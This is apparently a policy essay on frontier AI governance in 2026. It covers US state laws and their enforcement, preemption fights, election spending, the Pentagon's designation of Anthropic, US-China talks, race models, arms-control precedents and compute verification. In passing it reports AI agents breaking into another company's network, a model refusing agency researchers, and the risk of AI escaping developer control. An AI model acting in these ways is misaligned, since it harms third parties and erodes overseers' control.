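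California could fine a company for several violations at once, and SB 53 does not specify how to count them. A lawsuit by the attorney general would also bring bad publicity and might alarm customers. The resulting losses could easily exceed the fine, but they are much harder to predict. The state fines are therefore better suited to making a company publish a document, which costs little, than to making it accept a long delay.

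### Who would notice a violation

Employees are often the first to know that a company has skipped a test. SB 53 bars developers from retaliating against staff who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law to the authorities or certain people inside the company. If an employee shows that a report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and share the reports with directors every quarter.

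These protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical incidents. An engineer on another team who comes across a problem would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. The legislature removed contractors from the bill late in the process, according to an analysis by the California Assembly. That probably leaves out many of the outside evaluators who now work inside AI companies to find problems.

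The EU's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. Keith (2026) reported in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that Utah state representative Doug Fiefia plans to reintroduce a bill that would protect employees who disclose problems.

Enforcement of the new laws has barely begun. The Commission has had its enforcement powers for only a few months, and New York's law is not yet in force. California's first public report on incidents is due in 2027 and will not name the companies involved.

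The most prominent American inquiry relies on older consumer law. The FTC opened an investigation of Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers in the summer and confirmed it on 30 September, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) reported that the agency is examining allegations of unfair or deceptive acts and could formally demand information. As of the day after the confirmation, the agency had not said whether it had found any violations, according to Keith's *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* (2026).

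Consumer law might apply to a company that advertises a safeguard it does not use, but it is less suited to one that honestly describes a dangerous plan and carries it out.

### How the rules were softened

The incentives of the race also influence how companies and governments shape the rules themselves. Late amendments cut SB 53's maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. New York cut its fines from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Even the original $30 million was only eight hours of Anthropic's revenue. Governor Kathy Hochul said she narrowed the bill because it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). That might explain clearer definitions, but not smaller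 fines.

The EU postponed a different part of its Act, the duties for "high-risk" uses of AI such as recruitment and credit scoring. These were due to apply from August 2026, but a law that came into force six days before the deadline moved them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The Commission had proposed the change as part of a drive to make European business more competitive, and it also argued that the technical standards companies needed were late. The dates for general-purpose models did not change, so the EU retreated more on how businesses use AI than on how developers build it.

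In the United States, the dispute has been over whether federal law should override state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump signed an executive order that created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and withheld some broadband funding from states with "onerous" ones, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). In July 2026 the FTC proposed declaring in a policy statement that federal law already overrides some state AI rules.

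None of these actions was a statute, and it is disputed whether the executive branch can override state law without one. Even so, the expected expense of fighting a lawsuit can lead a state to weaken its law. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) recounts that Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued over Colorado's AI law, and that the state replaced it with a weaker one before any ruling. Colorado may have had other reasons for the change.

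The main bill in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July. It would have stopped states from imposing new transparency, auditing and incident-reporting duties on developers. An earlier draft by the two proposed overriding state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Fiefia objected that three years is "a lifetime in AI".

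After Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, Trahan published an outline that would make the federal law a minimum and let stricter state laws stand. The new version would also require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build their successors, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. His support matters because the Democrats' 56 Senate seats leave them four votes short of the 60 needed to overcome a filibuster and 11 short of overriding a veto.

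### Money in the 2026 elections

Two networks of super PACs fought over AI regulation. Super PACs are committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, whose backers include the investor Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wanted light federal rules. Public First, whose backers include Anthropic and Amodei, wanted stricter ones.

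| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates for Congress who won | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |

These figures come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. They overstate Leading the Future's success because it backed many candidates in safe seats. Stan (2026) reported in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that most Republicans with AI super PAC support lost. The counts may differ because they cover different races. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026) reported in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* that both networks largely stayed out of general-election contests after backing candidates in the primaries. In South Carolina, Leading the Future spent more than $4.1 million on a Republican Senate candidate who lost a state that Trump had won by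 18 points.

The network's best-known victory came in June, when Alex Bores, the architect of the RAISE Act, lost a primary for Congress even though Public First spent $15 million for him and Leading the Future spent $8 million against him. Other legislators may still have taken the defeat as a warning, but it also drew objections from OpenAI employees, after which Brockman withdrew a planned $25 million donation. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, won a seat in the House with Public First's help.

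Helping a candidate win does not guarantee their support on policy. Leading the Future spent over $2 million to support Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, who then backed state AI rules that its donors oppose. But money can buy access, which is more useful for blocking a federal law than for passing one, because a bill has to get through both houses and past the president.

### What voters were asked

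Public opinion pushes the other way, though how strongly depends on the question. In NBC's exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would harm society more than it would help. In the same poll, 56% called AI and data centres "crucial" or "a major factor" in their vote, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. That question combines AI with data centres, which 43 cities voted to restrict on the same day. A voter who worries about the electricity a local data centre uses may have no opinion on how long OpenAI should test a model.

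In a 2025 survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a non-profit that studies technology and national security, 80% of American adults preferred that the government keep rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI developed more slowly. Only 9% preferred to develop it as quickly as possible with fewer rules. The question left out how much slower development would be and the possibility that a rival country might go faster, so the answers show support for some delay rather than for any particular law.

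### Equal burdens and unequal firms

The main argument for binding rules is that they keep careful developers from falling behind careless ones. The three laws only partly achieve this, because a company with a strict framework still carries a heavier burden than one with a lax framework. Their disclosure duties may also help companies that would be careful if they expected their rivals to be, because penalties for lying give them some reason to trust a rival's published framework.

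The objection is that fixed costs take a larger share of a small company's revenue. If compliance costs $10 million a year, Anthropic would pay about 0.03% of its revenue at its early 2026 rate, and a company with $500 million in revenue would pay 2%. California and New York reduce this problem by exempting smaller developers from most of the duties. The EU's presumption of systemic risk depends on computing power, so it can also apply to a start-up with little revenue.

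Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, argues that conflicting state rules are especially expensive for small businesses. His argument supports a single national standard, but not necessarily a weak one. The CCIA estimates that overriding state AI laws would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion by 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and the faster adoption is an assumption made by the CCIA's own economist. The estimate also covers state AI laws of every kind, so it is little help in judging the cost of rules for a few frontier developers.

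Developers could not avoid these laws just by moving their laboratories abroad, as some critics expect strict rules to make them do. The EU's law covers models sold in Europe wherever they were built, and New York's covers models deployed in New York. A developer would also have to give up its customers in those places, which few would do to save the cost of publishing a framework. A legal limit on training speed would be a stronger reason to leave, and it would not bind a foreign developer that sells mainly in its own country.

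## Rivalry between states

A national law can bind every developer in a country, but nobody can bind the country's government in the same way. A customer can sue a company that breaks a contract, and a regulator can fine it. No court or regulator has that kind of power over the United States or China. Governments also keep their military programmes secret, so a rival may not discover a broken promise for years. A government that fears falling behind can reward domestic developers for speed with contracts, subsidies and lighter rules.

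Chatham House, a London think tank, argues that these conditions make enforceable agreements on AI politically untenable for both leading powers. The United States can already regulate its own companies, so it has no incentive to accept international limits. China cannot accept inspections that would give outsiders access to confidential model weights and training processes. The think tank expects lasting rules to emerge, if at all, after a crisis has made inaction worse for states than cooperation.

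States have one advantage over companies in reaching an agreement. Nearly all frontier developers are in two countries, so few states would need to sign, and each government could enforce the agreement on its own companies.

### The Pentagon and its supplier

In 2026 the US government punished Anthropic for refusing to let the military use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026) says that current models are too unreliable for such weapons and that such surveillance violates fundamental rights. In March the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, declared the company a supply-chain risk under two laws. This allowed it to bar contractors from using Anthropic's products in their work for the military. According to Anthropic, the government had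 never publicly applied the label to an American company before.

The courts have disagreed about the designations. In August a federal judge in California called one "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the government had shown that Claude refused to answer questions from researchers at one agency and that Anthropic had objected to a possible military operation. The majority thought it reasonable to fear that the model might refuse to cooperate during an operation and that people might die as a result.

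According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority also held that the law did not require malicious intent, and that the designation resulted from failed contract talks, not from Anthropic's public comments about AI. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the court will probably grant the request.

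The penalty was narrower than the label suggests. *Where things stand with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) points out that it covers only the use of Claude in the department's own contracts, and it did not stop Anthropic's record share sale in November. Because the dispute was about how the military could use a model, not how fast Anthropic should build one, it is weak evidence that the government would punish a company for testing longer. But a developer that wants to withhold a militarily useful model now has to consider the possibility of punishment. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* (2026) notes that the ruling could affect other American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with what the government wants to do.

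### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

In September the US and Chinese governments set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for incidents, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said on 10 November that he also expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes him as saying that neither side should have illusions about their differences.

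Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen nine days later. According to Bessent, they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) adds that China's state news agency reported more generally that Xi called for AI to remain under human control.

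The day before the meeting, government lawyers had opposed Anthropic's request for a rehearing, in a dispute that began partly because the company would not allow fully autonomous weapons. The two positions are compatible if the government accepts limits it sets for itself but not limits set by a supplier. In that case, the restraint lasts only as long as the government wants it to.

None of these agreements slows AI development. At the summit in Shenzhen, Trump said the United States would oppose "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI" (superintelligence, his preferred term). The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) reports that he also called for care in managing the technology's "bad elements". The incident channel could still be useful. If an American company's agents broke into a Chinese network,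 as OpenAI's broke into Hugging Face, a quick call might stop Beijing from treating the accident as an attack. But the channel works only if a government is willing to admit that something has gone wrong.

### When a closer race is safer

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) finds that whether a longer lead makes a state safer, as governments often assume, depends on how hostile the rivals are and how capable the one behind is. In the model, two states learn about a technology over time, and each repeatedly chooses whether to deploy it or wait. The most powerful version a state can build is the most likely to win the race, but also to cause a disaster that harms both. Weaker versions are safer because the state understands them better.

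A simplified example shows how a closer race can be safer. Suppose a disaster does each state 100 units of harm, losing the race does 60, and the leader will win unless the laggard acts first. The laggard can rush out a system that has a 20% chance of causing a disaster, a 30% chance of winning and a 50% chance of failing harmlessly. Waiting brings it 60 units of harm, while rushing brings an expected 0.2 × 100 + 0.5 × 60, or 50, so it rushes. If it had caught up with the leader's knowledge, it might have understood the same system well enough to cut the chance of disaster to 5%.

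Suppose the rivals are less hostile, so that the harm from losing is only 30. The expected harm from rushing is 35, so the laggard waits and causes no disaster. If it catches up, and its better understanding turns the avoided disasters into wins, the expected harm from deploying is 20. It then deploys, adding a 5% risk of disaster, so the closer race is more dangerous. Even when the rivals are hostile, a laggard waits if it is too weak. If it has only a 5% chance of winning and a 75% chance of failing harmlessly, the expected harm from rushing is 65, compared with 60 from waiting.

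Stafford and colleagues also find that making a technology safer can make the race more dangerous. In one of their examples, losing the race is 30% as bad as a disaster. Both states deploy their most powerful version at every stage if each attempt has less than about a 17% chance of disaster, but they hold back if the chance is above about 20%. Research that cut the chance from 21% to 16% would therefore increase the overall risk. The companies in Gan's study also sped up in response to safety requirements. Safety research is more likely to help when the states are very hostile to each other, because they would be taking large risks anyway.

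### What rivals know about each other

In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, knowing a rival's capability usually lowers the risk, but raises it when a small lead has a large enough effect on who wins. In their main example, this happens once decisiveness, the model's measure of that effect, reaches about 6. At that level, a state that gained 0.1 in performance by dropping a tenth of its maximum precautions would win about 65% of races against an otherwise equal rival. Openness can therefore raise the risk even when a race isn't close to winner-takes-all.

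The risk also rises if the loser's system can cause a disaster, because each state then relies partly on the other's care. When neither state knows its own or its rival's capability, hostility is 0.9 and both contribute equally to safety, the formula implies that each takes 45% fewer precautions than if only the winner's care mattered. The version in which either system can cause a disaster probably fits AI better, since a system doesn't have to be the world's most capable to escape its developer's control.

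A false belief about a rival can intensify an arms race, as it did in the late 1950s. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev, hoping to discourage the Americans, boasted that factories were turning out missiles like sausages. The US Air Force estimated that the Soviet Union could have hundreds of intercontinental missiles by 1959, and the supposed missile gap became an issue in the 1960 presidential election. Better intelligence had corrected the estimate by 1961, when the United States had 40 such missiles and the Soviet Union had 4.

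The correction did not end the build-up. The United States had about 1,000 of these missiles by the mid-1960s, so it built nearly all of them after learning that it was ahead. By then the programme had money and political support, and the Soviet Union had its own reasons to catch up. Accurate information about Chinese AI might likewise prevent a race if it came early, but do much less once companies and ministries had committed to one.

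Openness can also start a race. The Soviet Union publicly launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in October 1957. The United States hurried its own satellite programme, failed to launch a satellite in December and succeeded in January. Emery-Xu and colleagues use this as an example of close rivals speeding up when they can see each other's progress. Their historical cases illustrate their model but do not test it, and some fit badly. For example, they treat South Africa's secret nuclear programme as a case of a small gap between rivals, although South Africa built only six bombs and the superpowers had thousands.

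### Three treaties

Information alone may not be enough to calm a race, but states can also try to bind themselves by treaty. Three precedents differ in how well members could detect cheating, what they gave up by complying, and what happened to those that cheated.

| | Biological Weapons Convention | American treaties with Moscow on nuclear missiles | Montreal Protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | No inspections | Satellites, exchanges of data and on-site inspections | National reports and measurements of the atmosphere |
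| Cost of restraint | Low for a country with nuclear weapons | Moderate, since both sides kept enough to deter an attack | Fell as substitutes became available |
| Penalty for cheating | A complaint to the UN Security Council, where Moscow had a veto | The other side could leave and rearm | Possible loss of trade rights and, for poorer countries, aid |
| Result | The Soviet Union cheated on a huge scale | Large verified cuts, but the main treaties have ended | Almost complete phase-out |

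The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, but secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. In 1979 anthrax from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk killed at least 66 people. The government blamed contaminated meat, and President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the military's responsibility only in 1992. Ken Alibek, who helped run the programme before he defected, later wrote that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating too. The convention did not provide for inspections, so neither side could easily have reassured the other.

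Inspection worked better for missiles. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles, and each stationed inspectors outside one of the other's missile factories. A later treaty, New START, allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year. But inspection did not keep either treaty in force. The United States left the 1987 treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of building a banned missile. Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

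The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Members could not trade these chemicals with countries that stayed out, and a fund helped poorer members pay for substitutes. Chemical companies, including the largest producer, DuPont, could sell these. Cheating also left traces in the air. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, had been rising, and a year later others traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government tightened enforcement, and emissions fell again.

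Three cases are too few to show which feature mattered most, but they suggest where an AI treaty would struggle. Developers can easily copy model weights and hide them, as the Soviet Union hid its laboratories, although large data centres, like missile silos, are hard to hide. No substitute yet offers the benefits of frontier AI without the danger, so countries would give up more than they did under the Montreal Protocol. As under the Protocol, however, countries that stayed out could face a trade penalty, in this case losing access to the most advanced AI chips, which only a few companies make.

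### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that rivals can restrain each other without a treaty. A state that saw a competitor close to AI dominance would sabotage the project, first with spies or cyberattacks and, if those failed, by striking data centres or their power supply. Each state would expect this and so avoid bidding for dominance. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think it already describes the great powers' situation.

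No state knows when to strike a rival's AI project. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but AI improves gradually, in buildings where most of the work is ordinary business. A state that waits too long can no longer stop its rival, and one that acts too early has attacked a commercial project. A false belief that a rival is ahead, like the missile gap, could then start a war and not just an arms build-up. The threat of attack also gives each side a reason to hide and disperse its work. In the Intelligence Rising games, the losing bloc often used force, which is a reason to take the danger seriously but doesn't show how likely it is.

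Supporters can reply that deterrence doesn't need an exact threshold, because a government that is unsure how much its rival will tolerate has a reason to stay well below the limit. A data centre that uses as much power as a city is also hard to hide or move, which makes the threat of a military strike more credible, but not the threat of milder sabotage. A project that is eight months ahead and loses two months to a cyberattack is still six months ahead. The kinds of sabotage a state is likely to carry out may therefore be too weak to deter anyone, while stronger kinds may be too dangerous to threaten over anything but an obvious bid for dominance.

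### Verified limits on computing power

A limit on computing power is easier to check than a limit on capability, because chips are physical objects that inspectors can count. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit describes how this could work. Each chip would occasionally store a fingerprint of the model weights it was processing. The developer would keep a record of its training run, and inspectors would rerun short parts of the training to check that the record matched the fingerprints. Regulators would also track who bought advanced chips.

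Inspectors would not need to check every chip. Suppose a country declares 100,000 chips and uses 1,000 of them for a forbidden training run. Inspectors who checked 300 chips at random would have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of picking at least one of the 1,000 and catching the run. This assumes that the fingerprints are reliable and that the country has no undeclared chips.

Better software also makes limits on computing power harder to enforce. If the computing power needed to reach a given capability falls to a third of its previous level each year, it will fall to one twenty-seventh after three years. A limit that once covered a few enormous data centres would then have to cover many small ones. Governments could lower the limit every year, but inspections would become more intrusive and cheating easier. Computing limits are therefore better suited to delaying development for a few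 years than to banning it permanently.

Chatham House's point that China cannot open its model weights to outsiders applies to some forms of inspection more than others. New START inspectors counted the warheads on a missile while covers hid their design. Inspectors could similarly check AI chips to learn how much training took place without receiving the finished model. Repeating part of a training run would expose some secrets, however, unless inspectors used equipment that both sides trusted.

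Verification is not yet good enough to support a treaty. Satellites can find large data centres but cannot show what the chips inside are doing. Shavit's method depends on features that chips in ordinary use lack, and nobody has tested it against a government determined to cheat. Embedded evaluators have started work at two American companies, but they report to the public on those companies and cannot tell the US government what Chinese developers are doing. The publicly described plans for the US-China dialogue include sharing test methods and incident alerts, but not inspections.

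### Export controls

Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. On 16 November 2026 it tightened the rules to stop Chinese companies from using such chips in other countries' data centres. According to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, exporters now need licences for shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but companies based in the United States are exempt. The rule took effect on the day Trump and Xi met. China's commerce ministry said it was strongly dissatisfied and threatened countermeasures.

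Supporters of controls argue that a longer lead gives American developers time to be careful. Armstrong and colleagues' model supports this, since the leader can take more care when the runner-up is further behind. But in Stafford and colleagues' model, a capable and hostile competitor takes more risks when it is behind than when it has caught up. Chinese developers, whom Amodei puts only six to twelve months behind most of the time, are plainly capable. If controls slowed them by another six months, they might stay in the race and take more risks.

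Defenders of the controls can answer that a much longer lead would discourage the laggard altogether, and that a company with fewer chips can run fewer dangerous experiments. It is uncertain how long a lead the controls can create, because Chinese companies can train more efficiently, smuggle chips or buy them from domestic manufacturers. The leader must also use the extra time for safety. American policy doesn't require this, and Trump's opposition to anything that would "stifle" AI suggests that developers would be free to use the time to develop AI faster.

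A leading state could instead reward restraint with access to its technology. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a pact in which the leader shares some of its discoveries and the laggard agrees not to pursue a dangerous technology. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries that forgo nuclear weapons similarly get help with civilian nuclear power. Such a pact can be self-enforcing if the laggard would lose more by ending the exchange than it could gain by racing.

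Trump has suggested letting Nvidia sell its Blackwell chips to China in two or three years, when newer designs will have overtaken them. In HeadTopics' report of the remark, he asked for no safety measures in return. A government that wanted to trade chips for inspections would have to make the offer while China still needed the chips.
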